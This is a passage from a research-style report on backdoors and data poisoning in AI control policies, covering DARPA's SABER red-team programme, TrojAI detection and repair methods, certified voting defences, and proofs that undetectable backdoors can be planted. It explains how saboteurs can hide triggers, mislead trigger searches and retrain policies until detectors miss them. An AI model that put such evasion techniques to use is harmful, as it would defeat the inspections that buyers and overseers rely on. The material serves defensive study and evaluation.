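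The Pentagon has a set procedure for testing weapons against ordinary computer intrusion, but Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, told prospective bidders that it had no equivalent for AI. He said the department had no test range for AI red teams, no adequate tools or established tactics for them, and no guidelines for certifying them. His slides also mark eight points where an enemy could attack, and attacks at several of them would be training-time sabotage. An enemy could stage scenes that a vehicle's sensors will record as training data, break into the database, or alter the model directly. Once the vehicle is in use, an enemy could also add a backdoor trigger to the scene. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he argued that earlier work had concentrated too much on the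 model and too little on the whole chain from data collection to use.

SABER consists of two exercises of nine months each:

- The first uses an autonomous ground vehicle, which has to cross rough terrain to a goal. The red team tries to reduce its average speed by misleading the systems that locate the vehicle and map and classify its surroundings. The vehicle will probably have cameras, thermal sensors, satellite positioning, lidar and radar.
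- The second uses a drone with rotors, which its developers are equipping with AI so that it can finish a reconnaissance or strike mission when jamming cuts off the operator. The red team tries to make those missions fail. The drone will probably have only cameras and thermal sensors.

The ground vehicle probably runs RACER's software. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a bidder assumed this when asking a question, and DARPA answered without correcting the assumption. According to DVIDS (2026), the US military's media service, the software can run on any ground vehicle with suitable sensors, so a weakness in it could affect several types of vehicle.

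Each exercise has four experiments, each lasting about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. The first experiment uses only existing methods, to set a baseline. Contractors then supply new tools, and a government team uses them against vehicles that other research teams provide. The attackers start without passwords, model weights or preinstalled backdoors, although DARPA plans to vary how much they know about the target. The exercises include a working system for retraining the vehicle's AI. DARPA told bidders that it would test poisoned data, but did not guarantee that a vehicle's developers would retrain on the data the attackers planted.

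DARPA scores the red team with one number:

Effectiveness = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1, and the three θ weights add up to 1. DARPA wants the score to rise 10% above the baseline by the third month, 20% by the sixth and 40% by the ninth.

A higher score does not necessarily mean more damage. Suppose P has a weight of 0.5 and the other two have 0.25 each. An attack that halves the vehicle's speed, with T and C both at 0.8, scores 1.54. If the team halves the time and cost but slows the vehicle no further, the score rises to 2.22, an increase of 44%. That would meet the final target, and it would matter to an army because an enemy can repeat a cheap attack. But anyone who wants to know how badly a vehicle can fail would need to see P separately.

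Three contractors are known. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported contracts of $3.9 million for BAE Systems and $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin, both from February. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year contract worth $4 million. Kitware is working with Scientific Systems Company on attacks in the physical world and will take part in field tests.

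The programme lasts 24 months, with four months of preparation before the exercises and two months afterwards to write up the results. DARPA had planned to start in November 2025. If the programme instead started with the first contract in February 2026, the ground exercise would have begun in June, with three of its four experiments due by the end of November. The drone exercise would then run from March to November 2027. As of early December 2026, no results appear to be public. Much of the work is classified as secret and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish, so outsiders may never see detailed results.

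SABER's scope also limits what it can show about sabotaged control policies. It covers "discriminative" AI, meaning models that interpret sensor data, so its findings will apply mainly to perception and less to networks that output steering or thrust. It assesses weaknesses but does not develop defences, though the vehicle teams will get feedback. It measures how well a red team can attack a vehicle from now on, not whether someone has already sabotaged it. The most relevant result would come from the retraining system. If the red team poisoned the data and the retrained vehicle still passed its normal trials, that would be the first direct evidence from a military system that acceptance tests can miss sabotage.

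### Whether operational testing is enough

A programme manager with a fixed budget could reasonably argue that most buyers should rely on realistic testing alone. Ordinary faults are certain to occur, while nobody has confirmed a case of sabotage in service. Tests on the real machine, with real sensors, bad weather and a red team, can check for both. They also make sabotage harder, because the trigger must work despite dirt and glare but be rare enough not to occur during the tests. Searching for a hypothetical backdoor takes time away from testing ordinary performance, such as whether the vehicle can brake on wet grass.

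This argument is convincing for machines that few people would gain much from sabotaging, or whose failure would do little harm. If someone shows a trigger to a warehouse robot and it drops a box, the owner can switch it off and buy another. A learned controller for an office building's cooling is similar, provided the local control system still blocks dangerous settings. Owners of such machines would do better to spend their money on varied tests than on searching for triggers.

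The manager's argument is much weaker for a fleet of combat drones. It is based on how often the two kinds of failure happen, but an air force could lose most of its fleet to a single backdoor in the first hour of a war, before anyone had seen the backdoor work. An enemy who can gain that much would also find it worthwhile to study the buyer's test ranges and choose a trigger that is absent from them. The air force can make this harder by keeping some of its test conditions secret and changing them with each update, but it would still be relying on its testers to think of the right trigger.

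## Inspecting a finished policy for hidden behaviour

An inspector who has the policy's weights can look for signs of a backdoor inside the network, rather than only driving the vehicle and guessing what might set one off. TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme that used LavaWorld, paid teams of researchers to develop such inspections.

The programme produced two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical signs of sabotage in a network's weights without running it. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that would make the network misbehave.

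### Weight analysis

A backdoor is an extra rule, and storing it changes some of the network's weights. The last layer is one place to look for these changes. In a network that picks from a fixed list of options, this layer scores each option by multiplying internal signals by weights and adding up the results. A trigger that forces one option has to outweigh everything else in the input. According to Reese and colleagues, the weights for that option therefore tend to have an unusually large sum.

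Suppose the yard vehicle chooses between five actions, and the weights for each add up to 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 5.9. Dixon's Q-test, a standard check for a single outlier, divides the gap between the odd value and its nearest neighbour by the full range:

Q = (5.9 − 2.4) / (5.9 − 2.0) ≈ 0.90

With five values, a Q above about 0.71 would occur by chance less than one time in twenty, so the fifth action looks suspicious. But this finding comes from image classifiers, and there might be a good reason for a clean driving policy to favour going straight on. The inspector needs to know what clean policies for the same task look like.

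Most of TrojAI's weight analysis therefore learned the difference from examples. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes one of the simplest versions, which needs no knowledge of the trigger or of the network's outputs. It works as follows:

1. Collect many networks trained for the same task, some clean and some sabotaged, and label each one.
2. Write out each network's weights as one long list, rescaled so that layers with large numbers do not dominate. If all the networks started from the same pretrained model, subtract that model's weights, which leaves only what later training changed.
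3. Find the 25 blocks of weights that best separate the two groups, and then the 1,000 most useful single weights within those blocks.
4. Fit a formula that turns those 1,000 numbers, x, into a probability of sabotage: 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)). The fitting procedure chooses w and b to match the labels.
5. Apply the formula to the network the supplier delivered.

TrojAI came to judge detectors mainly by ROC-AUC. A detector gives each network a score, and the inspector rejects every network that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more sabotaged networks but also flags more clean ones. The ROC curve plots the share of sabotaged networks caught against the share of clean ones wrongly flagged at every threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen sabotaged network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one.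 A perfect detector has a ROC-AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has 0.5.

The order of the neurons complicates the comparison. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged but moves its weights to different places in the list. So if two networks started from different random weights, the 412th weight in one doesn't correspond to the 412th in the other. Sorting the weights by size avoids this problem. On small networks that recognise handwritten digits, it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting also discards information about position, and on one set of image networks it lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

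Other teams used summary statistics that do not depend on the order of the weights, such as the maximum, average and spread of the weights in each layer. One such detector took about ten minutes to process the whole LavaWorld test set.

The method's main advantage is speed, and its main drawback is that it gives the buyer only a score, with no trigger to show the supplier. It also works less well on large networks, where a saboteur can spread the backdoor over many tiny changes. Detection is also harder in a network much bigger than its task requires, because many of its weights do little for the task and can hold the backdoor. In a 2023 round on networks that find objects in pictures, as the recognisers in some drones do, the linear version scored between 0.51 and 0.56, barely better than guessing.

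### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the saboteur's signal. For a policy with a fixed list of actions, a basic version has these steps:

1. Take a varied set of ordinary observations, s.
2. Pick an action, a, that a saboteur might have wanted.
3. Add the same change, d, to every observation, and use the weights to calculate how adjusting each part of d would affect the probability of a.
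4. Adjust d to make a more likely, with a penalty for large changes, and repeat until it stops improving.
5. Do the same for every other action and compare the results.

In symbols, the search looks for the d that minimises

E[ L(π(s + d), a) ] + λ × size(d)

L is the error measure from the definition of a backdoor, here the probability that the policy does something other than a. λ sets how heavily the size of the change counts. In a clean policy for the yard vehicle, forcing full speed ahead from every position might require changing ten of the sixteen laser readings. If changing one reading is enough, the inspector has probably found a backdoor or a serious natural weakness. A red team searching for a change that upsets the policy in one situation would find many harmless oddities, but far fewer changes work in every situation.

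The search takes a lot of computing because an inspector has to repeat it for each possible action or, if the policy outputs a steering angle, for a range of angles. Several teams have found ways to speed it up. K-Arm, from Purdue University, focuses mostly on the options whose candidate trigger is shrinking fastest, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. TrojAI gave teams ten minutes to scan each object-detection network, but several existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. Purdue's ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds and reached a ROC-AUC of 0.93 in the 2023 round where linear weight analysis was little better than chance.

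Unlike weight analysis, trigger inversion can produce a patch that the buyer's testers can print and put in front of the vehicle. TrojAI's evaluators looked at patches that had fooled sabotaged traffic-sign classifiers more than 80% of the time. Of the patches that targeted a sign with a planted trigger, 73% caused the same misreading as the trigger.

The method assumes that the trigger is small, that it looks much the same each time, and that the calculation in step 3 points towards it. Researchers at Indiana University showed that a saboteur can break the last assumption with GRASP, a training method that changes how the network responds around the trigger and so leads the search away from it. Cryptographers have proved that a trainer can plant some backdoors that no practical inspection will find.

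For RL policies, a team at SRI International used the same kind of calculation without looking for a trigger. The team fed each policy ordinary observations and computed the Jacobian, a table of how much each part of the observation affects each action's score and the policy's estimate of future reward. In a clean LavaWorld policy, lava ahead lowered the score for moving forward. In the sabotaged policy shown as an example, nothing in the observation discouraged the agent from entering the lava. A classifier trained on these tables reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in LavaWorld and, without adjustment, 0.98 in a version with randomly placed lava. This suggests that the sign of sabotage carries over between similar tasks.

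### Searching for a trigger made of moves

A patch search cannot find a trigger that consists of an opponent's manoeuvres. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) instead trains a second agent to find moves that make the policy fail. Within 2,000 training iterations, a search found the trigger at least 11.6% of the time in simulated contests between four-legged robots and at least 36.6% of the time in contests between humanoids. The method found no triggers in clean policies. A buyer can repeat the search, and if the attempts were independent, 25 of them at 11.6% each would have a 95% chance of finding the trigger.

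Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, replace the second agent with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play Go. The program treats the opponent's possible moves as branches of a tree. It plays out some branches in a simulator, measures how badly the policy does in each, and explores the most damaging ones further. It looks for the sequence of moves that maximises

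E[ −(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) ]

where r is the policy's own reward. The program then replays the best candidates to check that they reliably cause the failure.

The method found the trigger in more than 99% of cases in the humanoid contests. In a simulated mobile-phone network with a well-hidden trigger, it raised the detection rate by more than 61 percentage points. But it counts any sequence that leads to a low return as a trigger, so it could also report a tactic that would beat a policy that had not been sabotaged. The buyer of a combat drone would want to know about both, but only a planted trigger would be a sign of sabotage.

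### What the supplier has to hand over

The methods differ in what they require, and a supplier may refuse to provide some of it.

| Method | From the supplier | From elsewhere | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight analysis | Weights | Labelled clean and sabotaged networks for the same task | A score |
| Trigger inversion | Weights and ordinary observations | Computing time | A possible trigger |
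| Jacobian method | Weights and ordinary observations | Labelled clean and sabotaged policies | A score |
| Tree search | A copy of the policy that runs | A simulator | A possible sequence of moves |

Companies that sell autonomy software may treat their weights as a trade secret. Of the nine defences that Chen and colleagues compare, including their own, six need access to the weights and five need clean data. A buyer who receives only a sealed computer can still use tree search with a simulator that the supplier could not have rigged.

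Buyers who receive frequent updates could also ask for the weights of each version. Reese and colleagues report that detection was significantly easier when networks came from a single known starting model, because inspectors could examine just the changes. A small update to a drone's policy should be easier to inspect for the same reason. Comparing versions would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the earlier one.

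### TrojAI's results for reinforcement learning

TrojAI's evaluators analysed the results of three rounds on RL policies. The tasks were the randomised LavaWorld, the coloured-wall memory task, and driving a simulated car among moving bystanders.

| Round | Policies in the set | Submissions counted | Mean ROC-AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomised LavaWorld, August 2023 | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
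| Coloured walls, September 2024 | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
| Simulated car, October 2024 | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

These averages cover only detectors that reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.85, analysed more than half of the policies, and were not confidently wrong too often. The average across all submissions would be lower. The best detector in the car round reached 0.999.

The results are still impressive because several of the triggers were natural parts of the scene, such as a cross of lava or a formation of bystanders, that acceptance tests would rarely have included. For small policies like these, inspection can find backdoors that ordinary testing would miss.

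Some sabotaged and clean policies were harder to tell apart than others. The evaluators compared how often the counted detectors gave the right answer for policies with and without various features:

| Feature | Right answers with it | Right answers without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured walls: high reward in normal episodes | 85% | 95% |
| Simulated car: success rate of at least 98.5% | 84% | 94% |
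| Simulated car: deeper network | 84% | 95% |
| Simulated car: narrower network | 85% | 94% |

The first two rows are bad news for buyers, because the policies companies sell usually perform well. A careful saboteur would also train the policy thoroughly so that it passed its trials, which might make the backdoor harder to detect.

Detectors also did worse on some trigger patterns. In the coloured-wall round, they were right 29% of the time about one pattern of nine colours, and between 53% and 59% about three others. Each figure covers 17 judgements, which is consistent with 17 detectors each judging a single policy, so the patterns may have had little effect on accuracy. The evaluators could not draw reliable conclusions of this kind for the randomised LavaWorld.

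### Why a real buyer would do worse

TrojAI gave its teams a large advantage by supplying labelled examples. For the first LavaWorld round they had 238 policies for the same task, each marked clean or sabotaged, and for the randomised version they had 222. An air force that wanted to inspect a drone policy in the same way would have to train a few hundred drone policies of its own and sabotage about half of them. It would need a simulator and reward function close to the supplier's, and with those it could train the policy itself instead of buying it.

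The programme released fewer examples in later rounds, sometimes only one clean and one sabotaged network, to make the problem more realistic. Detectors often did poorly outside the setting they were built for. In the early image rounds, for example, one team's detectors did well in their own round but badly in the rounds before and after it. Adapting a method from images to text took the teams a lot of extra work. The Jacobian method worked in both LavaWorlds, which is encouraging, but the two tasks have the same kind of grid, lava and goal.

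In all three RL tasks, the trainers also used a familiar kind of sabotage, planting the backdoor by changing the reward when the trigger was present. A detector trained on those examples might not recognise a backdoor planted through a rigged simulator, as in the Daze attack, which researchers published only in 2026. A real saboteur could also download TrojAI's published detectors and retrain the policy until none of them flagged it.

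A saboteur could use a backdoor that works only some of the time, hoping to leave fainter traces, but this may do little to prevent detection. When TrojAI's evaluators tried existing detectors on text networks whose triggers mostly worked 10% to 40% of the time, the typical detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. On language models, however, some detectors did much worse on the weaker backdoors.

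Size is probably the most serious difference. The policies in the RL rounds were tiny by current standards, and some had layers of only 32 neurons. In April 2024, four teams scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00 in a round on large language models, but it had only 12 models. In the larger round that followed in October 2024, no detector reached 0.6. Vision-language-action models, which let robots follow written instructions, are usually built from large pretrained models of the same general type, so the October result may be a better guide for them than the 0.95 for the simulated car.

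### What an alarm means

Even a very good detector will raise mostly false alarms if sabotage is rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of sabotaged policies and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If inspectors run it on 100,000 policies and nearly all are clean, it will wrongly flag about 5,000 of them, far more than the number of sabotaged policies it catches.

| | One in 1,000 sabotaged | One in 20 sabotaged |
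| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotaged policies | 100 | 5,000 |
| Sabotaged and flagged | 95 | 4,750 |
| Clean but flagged | 4,995 | 4,750 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 2% | 50% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but clean policies are so common in the first that the 5% it wrongly flags far outnumber all the sabotaged ones. Nobody knows what share of control policies are sabotaged. Since there is no confirmed case in service, one in 1,000 may well be too high for most buyers. One in 20 might be reasonable for a policy that a hostile state had the motive and access to sabotage.

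A detector this good would also need a higher ROC-AUC than TrojAI's average for the simulated car. If the scores of clean and sabotaged policies follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 95% of sabotaged policies and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones has a ROC-AUC of about 0.99. With a ROC-AUC of 0.95, a detector set to make both kinds of error equally often would catch about 88% of sabotaged policies and wrongly flag 12% of clean ones.

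The test sets were too small to show whether false alarms are rare enough. If half of the 48 policies in the coloured-wall round were clean, a detector that flagged none of those 24 could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 12%, at 95% confidence.

A pass is more informative than an alarm when sabotage is rare. In the first column, only five of the roughly 94,900 policies that pass are sabotaged, so a pass lowers the risk from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000. This assumes the detector catches 95% of backdoors. If it caught only half of a skilled saboteur's backdoors, a pass would only about halve the risk.

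False alarms are disruptive if every one of them grounds a fleet. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, an air force that installed a new version each week would get two or three a year, and its commanders might soon start to ignore them. A more sensible response to an alarm would be to inspect the new version more slowly and thoroughly before it goes into service. If one policy in 1,000 were sabotaged, and a second detector had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, about 27% of the policies that both detectors flagged would be sabotaged.

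### Clean networks that look sabotaged

Detectors tend to misjudge the same networks, so checking a policy with a second detector helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In most of TrojAI's early rounds, which covered images and text, at least half of the teams misjudged the same 4% to 14% of the clean networks.

The evaluators suspected that the misjudged networks contained natural trojans, accidental shortcuts that an outsider can exploit like a planted trigger. They looked for what these networks had in common and found that many had gone through heavier adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately disturbed inputs to make it more robust. In one text round, half of the misjudged networks had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 possible datasets. Neither pattern held in every round, and the evaluators did not establish that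 the networks contained natural trojans.

Purdue's Ex-Ray tries to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. It first identifies the internal features the network uses to tell two classes apart, such as ears for cats and dogs. If a suspicious patch only activates those features, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. If the patch works through something unrelated, Ex-Ray reports a backdoor. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17–41%.

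Either kind of trigger is a reason for a buyer to reject the policy, so this check helps more with finding the cause than with deciding whether to accept the policy. Inspectors waste time on alarms where the score is high but they find no input that makes the policy misbehave, and weight analysis cannot distinguish these alarms from real backdoors.

### Newer detectors for robots that follow instructions

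Recent detection methods for vision-language-action models mostly look for the trigger while the robot is running. This avoids searching through every possible trigger in advance, but the check must work in real time.

Two of these methods exploit the way a backdoored network concentrates on its trigger. *When Attention Betrays* finds that, in the later layers, the trigger draws an abnormal share of the network's attention, which sets how much each part of the input counts. Its defence, Bera, masks the suspicious parts of the camera image and reconstructs them before the robot acts. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, also look for a small region that drives the behaviour, then hide it and check whether a measure of the network's internal uncertainty returns to its usual range. Both methods reduced attack success without retraining the policy and largely preserved normal performance.

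Masking part of the image works as a defence only if the trigger is a compact object in it. Masking would not remove a trigger word from a written instruction, like the one that made a robot arm lock up after three poisoned recordings. A trigger made of two cars passing at once would also be hard to mask, because the cars fill much of the view and a driving policy should not ignore them.

*TMT* (2026) addresses the shortage of labelled examples. Its detector learns only from ordinary runs of the robot on familiar tasks, but must detect triggered backdoors on new tasks. Ordinary runs are a more realistic starting point than TrojAI's, since a buyer can record them without knowing how to sabotage a policy. In a test on a real robot, the detector caught every trigger and raised no false alarms. But even 100 runs without a false alarm would show only that the false-alarm rate was below 3%, and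 a robot may make thousands of runs a year.

### Repairing a sabotaged policy

A buyer who finds a backdoor may want to remove it and keep the policy. TrojAI measured such repairs with a score called fidelity:

Fidelity = (reduction in attack success rate / original attack success rate) × (performance after / performance before)

Suppose a repair cuts the attack success rate from 97% to 10% and lowers the policy's normal return from 0.82 to 0.78. Its fidelity is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.85. Even with this score, if an enemy showed the trigger to 1,000 repaired drones, the attack would still succeed on about 100.

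Reese and colleagues describe repairs to image and language models, so their figures may not apply to control policies. One repair, pruning, removes weights or neurons that the backdoor seems to use. In a round on traffic-sign classifiers, a simple version of pruning scored only 0.52 because it left some of the backdoor in place and made the networks worse at classifying ordinary signs.

Retraining on clean data can weaken a backdoor, but the network may keep it if nothing in the new data conflicts with it. The SEAM method therefore first trains the network on random answers, so that it forgets its proper task and the backdoor, and then teaches it the task again from a small set of correct examples. Doing the same for an RL policy would need a trustworthy simulator or log.

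Filtering cleans or rejects suspicious inputs without changing the weights. The best filter in the traffic-sign round corrected the network's internal signals and scored above 0.9, but its developers had trained it on 288 networks, half of them sabotaged. Triggers that belong to the normal environment are harder to filter. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) points out that a defender does not know what to look for, and that a clever saboteur will choose a trigger that fits the scene. It proposes looking instead for unusual activity among the policy's neurons, which requires access to the weights and examples of clean behaviour.

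Plan2Cleanse can also intervene while the policy is running. If it detects the opponent making moves similar to a trigger its search has already found, it simulates a few steps ahead and replaces the policy's action with a safer one. In the humanoid contests, this raised the sabotaged policy's win rate from 35% to 53%. The weights do not change, so the backdoor remains, and the method does not protect against triggers the search did not find. The machine also needs a reasonably accurate simulator on board and enough time to use it, which is easier on a slow ground vehicle than on a jet in a dogfight.

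TrojAI's final report concludes that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is still unsolved. Part of the backdoor may remain after any of these repairs, so a buyer who can wait should reject a sabotaged policy and have a new one trained from inputs that someone independent has examined. Repair makes more sense as a temporary measure for machines that the owner cannot take out of service, and only if something other than the policy can stop them when the repair fails.

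## What can be proved about a policy and its training

A saboteur who knows how a detector works can train a policy to evade it. A mathematical proof is harder to evade because, if its assumptions are true, it holds for every method the saboteur might try. Researchers can prove that a limited number of poisoned recordings will not change a policy's decision, and they are developing ways to prove which data a policy was trained on. They have also proved how much a saboteur can hide from an inspector.

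### Training fifty policies and taking a vote

The simplest guarantee against poisoning comes from training many policies on separate parts of the data and choosing actions by vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the method for image classifiers, and *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to the logs used in offline RL.

Suppose a developer splits a log into 50 parts and trains one policy on each. In service, all 50 policies receive the same observation, and the machine takes the action with the most votes. In one situation, 40 policies vote to brake and 10 to accelerate. A saboteur who fully controls one part of the data can move one vote from braking to accelerating, which narrows the gap by two votes.

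| Parts altered | Votes to brake | Votes to accelerate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 14 | 26 | 24 |
| 15 | 25 | 25 |
| 16 | 24 | 26 |

Altering 14 parts cannot change the choice, whatever the saboteur puts in them. Altering 15 produces a tie, which a fixed rule has to break. In general, if the winning action has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the choice is safe against K altered parts, where

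K = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one. Wu and colleagues prove that this is the best possible guarantee for a simple vote.

The proof requires that the choice of part for each recording dep
only on that recording. For the Atari games, Wu and colleagues add up the pixel values in a recording, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder to choose the part. If the developer instead assigned recordings to the parts in rotation, one extra recording near the start would move every later one to a different part and could change all 50 policies. Under the pixel rule, adding or deleting a recording affects only one part. Altering a recording can affect two, because the altered version may belong in a different part. Changing 14 parts therefore takes at least 14 added recordings or 7 altered ones.

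The guarantee also applies when a buyer has only the delivered data, which may already be poisoned. If policies trained on that data vote 40 to 10, removing up to 14 poisoned recordings would not have changed the choice. The buyer can count the votes in any situation the machine encounters, including one with an unknown trigger. If a saboteur added three poisoned recordings to the log, at most three policies would have learned to respond to the trigger, and the other 47 would outvote them unless those 47 were closely divided.

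The vote protects only against sabotage that reaches a minority of the parts. A labelling firm that altered 10% of the records, as in Chen and colleagues' driving experiment, would almost certainly reach every part, as would a rigged simulator that generated the whole log. Wu and colleagues warn users not to trust the guarantee if the attacker can change a large number of recordings or modify the training algorithm. The guarantee also does not ensure that the choice is right. If the data contains an accidental shortcut, all 50 policies may learn it and vote for the same mistake.

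### From one decision to a whole run

A vehicle makes thousands of decisions, and the guarantee for a whole run is only as strong as the guarantee for its closest vote. If 99% of the decisions in a 1,000-step run could withstand ten altered parts, the other ten decisions could not, and one of those might cause a crash. Close votes also tend to come at moments when a mistake matters, which Wu and colleagues call bottleneck states, such as when the ball nears the paddle in Breakout.

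A changed decision also takes the machine into situations it would not otherwise have met, where the policies vote again. To put a lower limit on the total reward, Wu and colleagues have to follow every route the saboteur could cause. At each step, their program lists the actions that could win the vote if K parts were altered, simulates each one and continues from there. The lowest total on any route is the guaranteed minimum. If two actions were possible at each of 20 steps, the program would have more than a million routes to follow. The guarantee also requires that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is not true of a real road.

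The program therefore had to stop early. According to *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), it covered 400 of the usual 2,000 steps in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, and 75 of 600 in Breakout.

Counting votes from several recent steps can strengthen a close decision. In an example from Wu and colleagues, six policies split three to three, so altering one policy could change the action. Over the last seven steps, however, the same policies cast 36 votes for one action and 6 for the other. Altering two policies could switch at most 14 votes, which would still leave that action ahead by 22 to 20. But a machine that counts old votes reacts slowly to anything new.

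### What the guarantee costs

The table compares average scores for one policy trained on all the data with those for 50 policies that vote. Highway is a simple driving simulation.

| Task | One policy | Vote of 50 | Vote of 50 over the last four steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway | 12.0 | 10.95 | 11.65 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 |

The simple vote lowered the score slightly in Freeway, not at all in Highway, and by more than a third in Breakout. The Breakout comparison is imprecise because the single policy's scores varied enormously over the 20 runs. Counting old votes ruined performance in the two tasks that need quick reactions.

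Running 50 networks also takes time. In the version that chooses how many past steps to count, a Freeway run took 79 seconds instead of 2.5, and a Breakout run took 108 seconds instead of 2. A slow ground vehicle could probably tolerate this delay more easily than a jet.

A larger problem is that each policy learns from only a fiftieth of the data. Bühler and Schutera trained their robot arm on 320 clean recordings, so 50 parts would have had six or seven each, probably too few to learn the task. Using fewer parts would produce better policies, but the vote would tolerate fewer poisoned recordings. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn and the developer has N, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. A developer with 100,000 recordings of a task that takes 2,000 to learn could therefore tolerate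 at most roughly 50. If the conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and developers can improve the guarantee mainly by collecting more data or using training methods that need fewer recordings.

The guarantees cover small amounts of poisoning compared with the published attacks. Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies cannot withstand more than 25 altered parts. Twenty-five recordings would be about 0.02% of the 121,892 in the Freeway log, whereas Bühler and Schutera poisoned about 1% of their training set.

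Voting may work better in practice than the proof can guarantee. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested a vote of 20 language models, each trained on its own share of the data, after an attack on 10% of that data. This was enough to reach every share if the poison was spread evenly. In one test, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the vote. An attack designed to defeat voting might succeed more often.

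### Adding noise instead of voting

Liu and Cullen, who also worked on the SCAB attack through practice opponents, use differential privacy, a technique developed to protect personal data. It adds random noise to each update of the weights, so that a few records can have only a limited effect on the finished policy. From this, Liu and colleagues derive a lower limit on the expected return:

J′ ≥ e^(−ε) × (J − bδ)

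J is the expected return after training on clean data, J′ is the return after a saboteur has changed up to r records, and b is the largest possible return. ε and δ measure how much r changes can affect the training. They grow with r and shrink as the developer adds noise. If δ is negligible and ε is 0.69, the poisoned policy is guaranteed at least half the clean return. Unlike COPA, this method works for continuous actions such as steering angles, for environments that involve chance, and for runs of any length.

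In Freeway, Liu and colleagues' new method guarantees at least half the clean return with 7.17% of the recorded runs poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The gap is smaller when counted in runs, because the two percentages seem to refer to logs of very different sizes. Liu and colleagues' log had 976 runs, and 0.008% of that would be less than a tenth of one run. In COPA's original log, 0.008% is about 10 runs, compared with 70 for the new method. In Breakout, the numbers are about 16 for COPA and 75 for the new method.

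Noise also makes the policy worse. With the standard Deep Q-Network algorithm, the highest noise setting lowered the average score from 20.1 to 16.0 in Freeway and from 385 to 268 in Breakout. In a simulated running robot with continuous controls, the score fell from 96.5 to 83.4.

A guaranteed return offers little protection against a backdoor, because a backdoored policy earns a good return when the trigger is absent. The inequality would also hold for runs with the trigger, but the buyer would have to know the trigger to measure J in those runs. Guarantees for individual actions are more useful because the buyer can check them in any situation. Liu and colleagues also provide these, but only for policies that choose from a fixed list of actions.

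Several recent methods try to reduce these drawbacks by assuming a more limited saboteur. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) considers only changed labels and calculates how many it would take to change each vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. In some cases, splitting the data into 10 parts with this calculation gave a stronger guarantee than splitting it into 1,000 without it. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) applies another method to a network that predicts steering angles from camera images. The researchers pretrained the network on five driving videos, then retrained its final layers on a sixth with difficult lighting and calculated how large the steering errors could become if some of the sixth video's labels were false. This limit on the error rose with the number of suspect labels, and it holds only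 if the first five videos are clean.

These guarantees concern recorded data. For policies that learn by trial and error, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) examines which tasks resist a saboteur who alters the rewards. For a simplified class of tasks, it gives a calculation that separates those where a saboteur can force a chosen policy with little alteration from those where the alteration needed keeps growing in proportion to the length of training. The calculation also predicted which attacks would succeed in more realistic environments. It would not cover the rigged simulator of Rathbun and colleagues, which does not alter the reward function.

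### Backdoors that no practical inspection can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, proves that a dishonest trainer can defeat inspection and gives constructions for two situations.

If the buyer can run the network but not examine its weights, the trainer can use a digital signature to hide the backdoor. The trainer adds a component that changes the output only when small details of the input, such as the last digits of some of its numbers, form a valid signature for the rest. Nobody can forge a signature without the trainer's private key, so testing will not find an input on which the altered network differs from the original. Collecting examples of triggered inputs does not help the buyer find others, because each signature is valid for only one input. The method works for any classifier, and the trainer can make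 the backdoor survive further training.

Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights is harder. The construction for this case applies to networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution with a secret direction built into it. Moving an input a short way in that direction changes the output. An inspector who sees the weights, the training data and even the random numbers may still be unable to tell that anything is wrong.

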